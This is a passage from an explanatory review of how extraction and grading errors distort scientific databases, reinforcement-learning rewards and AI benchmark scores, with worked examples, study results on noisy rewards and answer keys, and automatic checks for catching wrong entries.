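Nobody knows every error in a real database, so the same researchers built an artificial one with 400 imaginary materials and about 1,300 reported values. Just over half of the materials appeared in only one report. The researchers corrupted 15% of the values in seven ways, such as shifting the decimal point, substituting another material's value or inventing a number, and then measured how many errors each check found.

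| Check | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Physical relation to other reported quantities | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement with other reports on the same material | 58% | 98% |
| Agreement with a model trained on the other records | 72% | 84% |
| All checks combined, including a range check | 81% | 85% |

At these rates, about 195 of 1,300 values are wrong. The combined checks flag roughly 186 values, of which 158 are real errors and 28 are false alarms. They miss about 37 errors, many of which are plausible values. The checks found every unit error but only 55% of the values wrongly taken from another material.

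Comparing reports doesn't help when a material appears in only one or two of them, as new materials usually do. The model-based check can help there because it uses similar materials. But this test was easy for it because the artificial property depended closely on the features the model could use. The percentages are a better guide to each check's strengths than to its performance on a real database.

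When 15% of the training values were wrong, the trained model's average error on new materials rose by 32%. Cleaning the data removed nearly all of that increase. One reason for the increase is that the training method penalised the square of each error on a logarithmic scale, so a value wrong by a factor of 1,000 counted about as much as 5,000 correct ones.

The researchers trained a model on the real electro-optic database with and without the step that compares reports from different papers. Without it, a score for predictive skill fell from 0.456 to 0.373, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average. This is direct evidence of harm in real data, although the test values came from the same database and may also contain errors. In the artificial benchmark, errors in the test data nearly doubled the model's apparent error and made cleaning look less useful than it was.

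### Why a search for the best material selects errors

People often build these databases to find a material with an unusually high value of some property. Suppose a database lists 1,000 materials whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and 20 of the entries (2%) are missing their decimal point, which makes the stored values ten times too high. About 18 of those 20 materials have a true value above 10, so their stored values exceed 100 and rank above every correct entry. A researcher who picks the top 20 gets about 18 errors and 2 good materials, an error rate of about 90% compared with 2% in the whole database.

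Extraction errors can also make a value too low. If the best material's value is recorded as ten times too low, the material drops out of the ranking and nobody looks at it again.

The artificial benchmark had the same problem. When 15% of the records had errors, 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong, and cleaning the data reduced that share to 1%. Even when 5% of the records had errors, 39% of the twenty largest values were wrong. In a real example, an earlier run of the electro-optic pipeline gave cadmium telluride a coefficient of 110 picometres per volt. The paper's value was 15.5, and the "110" was the name of a crystal direction.

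The 89% applies to a ranking of stored values. Researchers more often train a model on the data and then search for the material with the highest predicted value. A model that fits the errors closely would steer that search towards them, but the errors would have less effect on a model that smooths over isolated values. The benchmark didn't measure how many of the top predictions were errors.

Cleaning can also remove correct data, because an exceptional material looks like an error. When the researchers ran the model-based check on their 232 real records, it flagged 20, and about half of those were legitimate. They therefore recommend having a person review flagged values or giving them less weight in training, and never deleting them automatically.

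### Wrong answers as rewards

Language models can also learn from extracted data. Developers collect questions with known answers from sources such as textbooks, exams and online forums. The answer may be at the end of a long worked solution or in a forum reply, so the extracting model may have to find the question, identify the final answer and store it in a short form. It could store an intermediate result, pair exercise 12 with the answer to exercise 13, or drop a condition from the question, and the resulting pair would look like a correct one.

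Many developers use these pairs for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers each question several times, and software gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored one and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version called GRPO, the training signal for each attempt is

(reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

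Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the stored answer is 21. Out of 16 attempts, 12 give the correct answer and get a reward of 0, while 4 give 21 and get a reward of 1. Subtracting the average reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives a training signal of about +1.7 for each wrong attempt and −0.6 for each correct one, so training on this question makes the wrong answer more likely. If no attempt had given 21, all the rewards would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Wrong stored answers therefore do the most harm when they match mistakes the model already tends to make.

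### The dispute over noisy rewards

Several researchers have reported that such errors hardly matter. In one experiment, a model trained entirely on wrong mathematics answers came within 5 percentage points of one trained on correct answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and in other cases the software hadn't recognised a correct answer written in a different format. They used GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 to find more of these cases and removed 16.4% of the dataset.

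They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the 12,769 problems that remained. When trained with only wrong answers, it scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct ones, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the wrong answers itself, so it matched them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Using random whole numbers as the answers did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training.

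No developer would knowingly use a dataset with only wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the average score fell by 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang also tested five modified training methods with half of the answers wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary training on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used real mistakes from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries, which is used to train models to turn questions into queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. On a corrected test set, models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original version. This shows that ordinary annotation errors can damage much larger models, at least when most of a small training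 set is wrong.

The disagreement comes partly from using "noise" to mean different things. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, distinguishes random mistakes in the reward from wrong stored answers that match the model's own errors. If the grading software randomly misjudges 20% of attempts, right answers still earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training favours right answers. But a wrong stored answer that matches the model's error rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up.

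Experiments with random mistakes tend to find smaller losses. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final accuracy from 75.9% to 72.0%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a loss of less than 2 points from reversing the rewards on up to 15% of questions, though reversing 10% of individual rewards led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points.

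That distinction doesn't explain every result. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistake, which should be the harmful kind of error. Yet most models stayed close to their normal accuracy with up to 30% of answers replaced. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. These results may be closer to Zhu and Kang's than the titles suggest, since both studies found small losses when few answers were wrong. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen, so most of the evidence comes from one family of models.

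### Training answers that a model extracted

The clearest test of the whole process, from extraction to a trained model, comes from medicine. Each question in MedCalc-Bench requires calculating a medical score, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a patient note. The dataset has about 10,000 training questions and 1,047 test questions. To create them, GPT-3.5 matched notes to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the necessary facts from each note, and a program calculated the stored answer.

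Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that at least 27% of the test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each score five times without seeing the stored answer, and used the result only when enough of the runs agreed. Physicians also calculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed questions. The new answers matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, while the original answers matched them 20% of the time.

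Extraction mistakes account for only part of the 27%. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible value. In other cases, the program counted a feature twice or the score didn't apply to the patient. The 27% is the error rate for the test questions. The training questions went through the same process, so their error rate is probably similar, but Ye and colleagues don't report it.

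They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original answers and one with the new ones. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Training on the original answers, despite their errors, raised accuracy to 38.4%. Training on the new answers raised it to 51.9%, more than twice the improvement.

The gap is larger than a typical user would see, because the 50 questions were the ones where the two sets of answers disagreed most. On 887 test questions the gap was 8.7 points, but these were graded against answers from the same Gemini process that had produced one copy's training data, which favours that copy. On related medical tests the gap was about 1 point. The experiment also used only one small model. But the two copies differed only in their training answers, so the experiment shows that errors in a dataset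 partly extracted by a model can make a model trained on it worse.

Incorrectly extracted textbook and forum answers could plausibly cause similar harm, but none of these studies measured how often models make such extraction errors. When researchers find wrong answers in mathematics and science training sets, the cause is usually unclear. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports an error rate of 15, presumably percent, from a manual inspection of open-rs, a set of about 7,000 problems compiled from other datasets. A person or a model could have introduced those errors at any earlier stage.

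The errors in open-rs were concentrated among easy-looking questions that had a "hard" label and no worked solution. Nearly all of these had wrong answers. A wrong stored answer can make an easy question seem hard, because a model's correct answer won't match it. Developers who keep only hard questions may therefore select errors, much as a search for the best material does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stored answers are wrong, and a model solves 90% of the other 950 questions. If the developer keeps only the questions where the model's answer didn't match, 95 correct pairs and up to 50 wrong ones remain, which raises the error rate from 5% to as much as 34%.

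The opposite filter keeps only the questions where a model can reproduce the stored answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes one for science and mathematics questions, added after the developers noticed wrong answer keys. GPT-OSS-120B confirmed about 80% of the question-answer pairs on its first attempt and another 8% with more attempts. It tried each remaining question 16 times, and the filter kept the question if any attempt matched. The questions it never confirmed would include some with wrong stored answers and some that were too hard for the model, so their number isn't an error rate. The filter probably removes most random mistakes, but each extra attempt gives a wrong stored answer another chance to match. The wrong answers that get through are ones a model tends to produce, and training rewards it for repeating them.

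## Wrong answer keys and misread answers in AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is usually the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. Wrong answers in a dataset can damage a model in training, and they also distort test scores, because a model that answers correctly loses the point. A correct answer can also lose the point when the key is right, because models usually answer in sentences and the scoring program may extract the wrong thing as the final answer.

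Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. A model that answers 12 loses the point if the answer key mistakenly lists 21. Even with the right key, a model that writes "12 eggs, which fill 1 box" loses the point if the scoring program takes the last number as the answer. Both results look like ordinary mistakes by the model. But a wrong key affects every model that answers correctly, while a misreading depends on how each model words its answer.

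### How a scoring program finds the answer

Many benchmarks use a text pattern (a regular expression) to extract the model's answer. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with a set phrase such as "The answer is", and the program takes the letter or number that comes next. This takes very little computation and gives the same result every time. But if a model puts asterisks around the letter to make it bold, a pattern that requires the letter straight after the phrase won't match. A pattern that ignores capitalization may match the "a" in "The answer is a surprising one: C", so the program records A instead of C.

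Other benchmarks give the response to a second language model. This model may extract the final answer for software to compare with the key, or it may act as a judge that sees both the response and the key and decides whether they match. A second model handles bold type and unusual wording easily, but the rest of the response can mislead it. Suppose a response correctly works out a dose of 45 mg but ends with "Final answer: 54 mg". Software that uses a text pattern extracts 54 and correctly marks the response wrong. A judge that sees 45 in the key may give credit because the working is right. If a response stops before it reaches an answer, a model asked to extract one may also supply its own, as models did with required fields in the *PhantomFill* test.

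### How often text patterns fail

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested text patterns on 36 open models and 15 benchmarks. They asked every model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They used another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to judge which responses were actually correct. Eleven people checked a sample of these verdicts and agreed with 97.5% of them.

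On mathematics questions, the pattern found no readable answer in more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's responses and about 20% of Qwen3 32B's. Failures were much rarer on multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, where failure rates were often close to zero for medium and large models.

Many of the unreadable responses were wrong anyway, so the failure rate overstates the harm. The failures lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 29.0 points and Qwen3 32B's by only 2.6. One possible reason is that the researchers cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, so a response to a hard problem could end before it reached a final answer.

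Even when the program found the answer, it could fail to recognise that the answer matched the key. The table shows the two effects separately for four cases.

| Model and task | Points lost to unreadable answers | Points lost in the comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 | −30.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 | −28.7 |
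| Gemma 3 27B, multiple choice | 0.1 | −0.2 (a gain) | +0.1 |

Gemma 3 27B followed the required format almost perfectly on the passage questions. But models often lost points by giving a long answer where the key had a few words, because the program scored answers by how closely their wording matched the key. Readers would not see this loss in a report that gives only the parsing-failure rate.

### Why misread answers change rankings

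If the program missed the same share of every model's correct answers, all the scores would fall in proportion and the ranking would stay the same. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *f* the share of its correct answers that the program misses. Ignoring wrong answers that get credit by accident, the measured score is

*a* × (1 − *f*).

A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81% if 10% of its correct answers are misread as wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 85% scores 84% if only 1% of its correct answers are misread, so it appears to be better. This differential error penalises a model for how it formats correct answers.

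In the test by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, pattern matching moved Qwen3 32B down about 18 places on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 4B's score barely changed, but it moved up 6 places because other models lost so many points.

The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a European open model, includes a smaller test in which a person marked three models' answers to 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests across many subjects, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table compares the person's results with those of a text pattern for two of the models.

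| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B, pattern | Qwen3 32B, person | Gemma 3 27B, pattern | Gemma 3 27B, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59% | 73% | 59% | 59% |
| GSM8K | 59% | 90% | 82% | 93% |
| GPQA | 54% | 62% | 46% | 46% |

On MMLU, Gemma led by one point when the pattern was used, but Qwen led by five with human marking. A one-point lead on 100 questions means little, so the size of the errors matters more than the reversal. On MMLU-Pro, the two models tied with the pattern, but Qwen led by 14 points with human marking. On GSM8K, Gemma led by 23 points with the pattern and by 3 with human marking. Gemma usually kept to the requested wording, while the pattern missed some of the ways that other models used bold type, italics and boxes. A better pattern would recover many of these answers, but the developers say finding the best one for each model would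 take a lot of tedious work.

### Decimal points and thousands separators

A scoring program can also find the right characters but read them as the wrong number. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) studied MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. They began with a widely used scoring program that deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal. Someone writing in German or French may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program reads as 2. It reads "10,00", meaning ten dollars and no cents, as 1,000.

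In French, this program gave GPT-5 a score of 80.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 88.4%. A program that handled these number formats better gave GPT-5 90.0% and Claude 91.2% on the same questions, narrowing the gap from 8.4 points to 1.2. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 86.4%, mainly because the model often answered in Bengali numerals, which the first program didn't convert.

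Based on the original scores, models also seemed worse at mathematics in other languages than in English. GPT-5's score was 17.6 points lower in French than in English. The new program removed 10 points of that gap, and correcting faulty questions and translations removed most of the rest, leaving 1.2 points.

The translation errors are closer to wrong keys than to misread answers. In the English version of one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the price, but in the German version each additional glass does. A model that correctly solves the German version doesn't match the key, which still gives the answer to the English version.

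Misread answers can greatly outnumber wrong answer keys. Stanford AI Lab reports on a review of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, using scores from the public HELM leaderboard. About 30 questions had a fault. Roughly 28 of those faults were in the grading, such as when the program rejected "$4.00" because the key was "4", and only about one was a wrong key.

### Judge models make their own errors

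Strong judge models avoid many of these problems. In the test by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, text patterns agreed with the reference verdicts on 88.1% of MMLU answers, while Qwen3 14B, used as a judge, agreed on 98.6%. But some judges did worse than the patterns. Qwen3 0.6B agreed on only 50.2%, no better than chance. On HotpotQA, a test with questions about passages, the pattern agreed with the reference verdicts on 75.6% of answers, while the largest version of JudgeLM, a model built for judging, agreed on 42.2%.

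Their solution is a small, 210-million-parameter model trained on about a million labelled answers only to decide whether an answer matches the key. It agreed with the reference verdicts on 98.5% of MMLU answers and 90.8% of HotpotQA answers. Another model produced both the training labels and the reference verdicts, so the small model may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

A judge model can make the score less accurate when the tested model already follows the answer format. For Gemma 3 27B, the pattern in *EuroLLM-22B* agreed with the person on every answer in three of the four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, one of those three, the three judge models gave an average score of 61%, which was two points too high. For the other two tested models, the judges' scores were still much more accurate than the pattern's.

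*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) shows how much evaluation results depend on the way a judge's verdicts are used. Pall tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The first scoring program accepted answers that matched the key exactly, had closely similar wording or contained exactly the same set of numbers. On calculation questions, the prompt told models to show their steps, so a correct answer could fail the number check because its working contained extra numbers.

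By this method, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had 101 failures and came last. Microsoft's phi4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, then judged every answer except those to yes-or-no questions. It accepted 93 of the DeepSeek model's apparent failures, leaving 8. That count excludes answers that the first program had accepted and the judge rejected.

| Scoring rule | DeepSeek model's failures | Rank among 12 models |
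|---|---|---|
| Text matching only | 101 | 12th |
| Judge's verdict is final | about 31 | 7th (tied) |
| Correct if either method accepts it | 8 | 1st (tied) |

The last rule can only raise scores. It suits cases where neither text matching nor the judge ever accepts a wrong answer, but both did here. Pall compared phi4-mini with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reviewed the 174 answers on which they disagreed, siding with Gemini 57% of the time and with phi4-mini 43% of the time. Phi4-mini had accepted ten of the DeepSeek model's answers in this group, and Pall thought seven were wrong. Phi4-mini was probably more reliable on the answers that weren't disputed, but the true number of failures is likely to be higher than 8.

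In an earlier check of 28 of Gemini's verdicts, all the mistakes involved giving credit to responses with sound working but a wrong final answer. Pall tested whether this favoured models that write long answers and found that length didn't predict which failures the judge would accept, after allowing for differences between tasks and models. It remains unclear why the two methods disagree so much about some models.

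Pall also defends text matching in one case, when a company's software has to read a model's output automatically, because an answer in the wrong format is then a failure. The score measures whether the software can use the output, and it is misleading only when someone presents it as a measure of knowledge.

Combining text patterns with a language model can work well if someone checks the results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked the same questions through chat websites and through the interfaces that programmers use. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on the websites, a difference that misread answers could easily have created. To extract answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions, the researchers used text patterns backed by GPT-4o-mini, and they processed responses from both sources the same way. They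 then checked 1,280 responses by hand and agreed with the extracted result for 98.7%. Most of the responses they checked were ones that the program had marked wrong or couldn't read, so the check would have found few wrong answers that the program had marked right.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. A less accurate model can score higher if its wrong answers match those in the key.

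| | Perfect model | Model that shares the key's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on 900 questions with a right key | 900 | 880 |
| Matches on 100 questions with a wrong key | 0 | 60 |
| Score | 90% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 92% |

The second model's true accuracy assumes that it answers the other 40 questions with wrong keys correctly. In general, if a share *w* of the keys is wrong, the score is

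(1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *s*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy on questions with a right key and *s* is the share of wrong keys that it matches. If an audit finds that 10% of the keys are wrong, any model that scores above 90% must have matched some of them. It may have made the same mistakes independently, guessed a wrong option or memorised the key.

One English problem in MGSM has an error in its answer key that a model could also make. Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rose by 40%. Lylah's original salary was $40,000 / 1.3, or $30,769, so their combined salary after the raise is $99,077. The key says $95,200, which comes from taking 30% off Adrien's salary to find Lylah's. A model that makes this common mistake is therefore marked correct, and the right answer is marked wrong. Peter and colleagues reworded the problem to fit the key.

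### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. People wrote the questions and the stored answers, so its errors show how a wrong answer key affects scores, but not how often language models create wrong keys. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, reports that nearly 1,000 subject experts supplied questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

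A question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed to match its answer key. This made the exam hard, but it also made questions with wrong keys more likely to pass. Keeping only "hard" questions can have a similar effect in training data. The organisers recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys that no model matched, those 2,100 would make up 16% of the 13,000. Reviewers then had to find these errors, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

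In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that 29% (± 3.7) had answers that conflicted with published evidence. One answer key gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, but scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson and expect it to be a solid. FutureHouse used human reviewers and its own AI tools, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

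The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against an answer, a rule the organisers considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the difference between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. An answer that conflicts with one paper also isn't always wrong.

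In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. Experts, with help from several models, confirmed 668 questions without changes and revised 1,143. They couldn't settle the other 689, often because the answer depended on unstated assumptions or specialist knowledge they lacked. Some revisions changed only the explanation, not the answer, so the number of wrong keys is lower than 1,143.

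One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny rounding differences between calculations on a graphics card. The revised key has the theoretical answer, which is exactly 100%.

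Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the changes.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
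| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or stored answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on these and 10 points overall, which implies that they make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. The order of the five models on the full exam stayed the same, which fits the idea that wrong keys mostly lower every model's score, whereas misread answers can affect one model much more than another. But on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

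Wrong keys also made the models seem more overconfident than they were, because the keys marked some confident, correct answers wrong. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 with the revised version.

The revised scores may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs, so the new keys may count some mistakes that models tend to make as correct. Some revisions also clarified questions, which would raise scores even if the old key was right. The team works at Alibaba and tested its Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, about as much as the other models.

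### When software or a model extracts the key

Errors also enter a benchmark when its builders use software to turn existing documents into questions and answers. ThaiExam was built from Thai school and investment exams using software that reads text from images. Stanford AI Lab reports that the software confused the Thai numeral for seven with the similar-looking numeral for three. This changed the meaning of questions, so the stored answers no longer matched them, even if the original exam was correct.

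Language models have helped to build other answer keys. For MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted facts from patient notes, and a program used them to calculate the stored answers. At least 27% of the test answers may be wrong or impossible to calculate. For PlotGround, human reviewers rejected 7.1% of the questions that Claude agents wrote. Both percentages include problems other than extraction errors by a model. Some of the MedCalc-Bench errors came from the calculation program or an unsuitable medical score, and the PlotGround reviewers also rejected questions because a figure was unreadable.

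When a model extracts the answer key, the key can also favour closely related models, which may share its errors, as the second model does in the 1,000-question example. Correcting the key with a different model may only change which models benefit. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the new MedCalc-Bench answers, so other Gemini models could benefit from the remaining errors.

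## Automatic checks for extraction errors

Software can look for wrong entries without a list of correct ones by comparing each entry with something else, such as a fixed rule, the rest of the record, the source text or a second extraction. A wrong entry goes undetected if it is consistent with whatever the software compares it with.

### Rules for formats and ranges

Schema and range checks catch words in numeric fields, negative ages and many misplaced decimal points. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* also converts all units to a standard form. It rejects any solar cell whose efficiency exceeds the Shockley–Queisser limit, the theoretical maximum for a cell with one light-absorbing material. But range checks can't catch a swap of two plausible values, such as the IPSOS survival times.

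Tighter ranges catch more errors but also reject more unusual true values. If a model records an average age of 72 as 27, an upper limit of 120 won't catch it. A lower limit of 60 would, but it would also reject the correct average from a trial that enrolled younger people.

Rules can also cover the structure of a whole record. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes extracting about 12,000 legal exam questions from PDF tables. Each question should have four options, with exactly one marked correct, but 40 records broke this rule. The PDF had extra spaces between the letters of one word, so the software didn't recognise it and dropped an option. A second extraction that allowed for the spacing recovered all 40. The rule can't detect a mistake that leaves the number of options unchanged, such as a missing word. A strange record may also match its source, as with one question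 that had a blank option in the original document.

### Arithmetic and physical laws

Some wrong values are possible on their own but conflict with other values in the record. Suppose a trial has 120 patients, 68 men and 52 women. If the model records 86 men, the groups add up to 138, so comparing their sum with the total catches the error. If the model swaps the two numbers, they still add up to 120 and the check misses the error.

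Recalculating a reported result from the extracted data can reveal less obvious mistakes. One example is the standard error stored as a standard deviation in the five-trial example, which more than doubled the pooled effect. With 100 patients per group, a difference of 2 points and a standard deviation of 10, a significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16. If the standard error of 1 is stored as the standard deviation, the recalculated p-value is far below 0.001, and software can flag the mismatch with the 0.16 reported in the paper.

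The same approach can catch records that combine values from different solar cells. A cell's efficiency is its current density times its voltage times its fill factor (a measure of how close it comes to its ideal output), divided by the power of the light. Under the standard test light of 100 mW/cm², a cell with 25 mA/cm², 1.10 V and a fill factor of 0.80 has an efficiency of 22%. If the model takes a voltage of 1.02 V from another cell, the formula gives 20.4% instead of the recorded 22%. The check misses the error if all four numbers come from the same wrong cell, because they still agree with each other.

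Physical laws can set limits that depend on the material. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* gives the example of battery electrodes, whose capacity in mAh/g can't exceed

*nF* / (3.6*M*),

where *n* is the number of electrons that each unit of the material can exchange, *F* is 96,485 coulombs per mole and *M* is the unit's molar mass in grams. Graphite stores one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms, so its limit is 96,485 / (3.6 × 72.07), or 372 mAh/g. If a model records 356 as 3,560, the check catches it, but 365 passes. In the electro-optic database, relations between several properties of the same crystal caught eight of ten planted errors.

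### Supporting quotations

Many systems prompt the model to copy the sentence that supports each entry. Software then searches the source for that sentence and may also check that it contains the extracted number. These checks catch invented quotations and many invented values.

But an entry can be wrong even when its quotation is genuine. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Pain fell to 4.2 in the exercise group and 5.0 in the control group." A model could record 4.2 for the control group and quote this sentence. Both checks would pass, because the paper contains the sentence and the sentence contains the number. Catching the error requires a person or a model to read the sentence and recognize that 4.2 belongs to the exercise group.

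In an earlier run of the electro-optic pipeline, nearly half of the false positives were the right number under the wrong label or condition. A quotation check would probably accept most of them. Omissions also pass this check, because a blank entry has no quotation to check. Requiring evidence for blanks doesn't help much, since papers rarely list what they leave out.

A strict text search also rejects some correct entries. If a paper reports 14 deaths in one subgroup and 8 in another, the correct total of 22 may not appear anywhere in its text. A hyphen at a line break can prevent a match too. Software can tolerate small differences in spelling and spacing, but it has to check a calculated value by repeating the calculation.

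### Repeated runs of one model

Running the same extraction several times shows which entries change. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested this on 18 papers about troponin C, a heart muscle protein that binds calcium. An earlier review had collected the papers' measurements of how strongly the protein binds calcium. Seven models each processed every paper five times through their public chat websites, extracting seven facts such as the temperature, the form of the protein and the binding strength.

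Across all the models, 76.4% of entries were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong every time. Comparing repeated runs could therefore expose about four in five of the entries that were wrong at least once. The rest were wrong in every run, and any with the same wrong value each time would look reliable.

Repeated runs can also improve the data if software keeps the most common answer. The table shows results for five of the models. In the last column, an entry counts as correct if at least three of the five runs got it right.

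| Model | Worst run | Best run | Average run | Correct in at least three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 93.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 95.2% | 82.5% | 89.0% |

Kimi K2.6 benefited the most. Four of its runs each scored about 79%, but a majority of its runs were right for 89% of entries, so the runs must have made partly different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't benefit at all.

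Consistency is a weaker sign of accuracy on harder tasks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an exercise in which 53 people asked OpenAI models difficult multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the results, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, but 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so its consistent answers were only slightly more accurate than its answers overall. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though, and finding a number in a paper is usually easier than answering these questions.

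Changes in an answer between repeated runs are particularly useful for spotting guesses. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026) describes a study in which reproducibility fell from 94.1% to 77.2% when the papers didn't explicitly report the information. If an entry keeps changing, the field may therefore need to be left blank. Reducing the model's randomness makes the runs match more often, but it can hide this warning without making the guess more accurate.

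### Agreement between different models

With two different models, a research team can accept the entries on which they agree and check the others. How well this works depends on how often both models are wrong about the same entry. If each is wrong on a share *e* of entries and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share on which both are wrong is

*e*² + *r* × *e* × (1 − *e*).

The table shows the expected numbers for two models that are each wrong on 5% of 1,000 entries.

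| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Only one model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 19 |

Each model makes 50 errors in every row. If the errors are independent, checking the disagreements finds nearly all of them. If the correlation is 0.8, up to 41 of each model's errors could go undetected, yet the data looks more reliable because the models disagree less often. These are upper limits, since the models still disagree when both are wrong but give different values.

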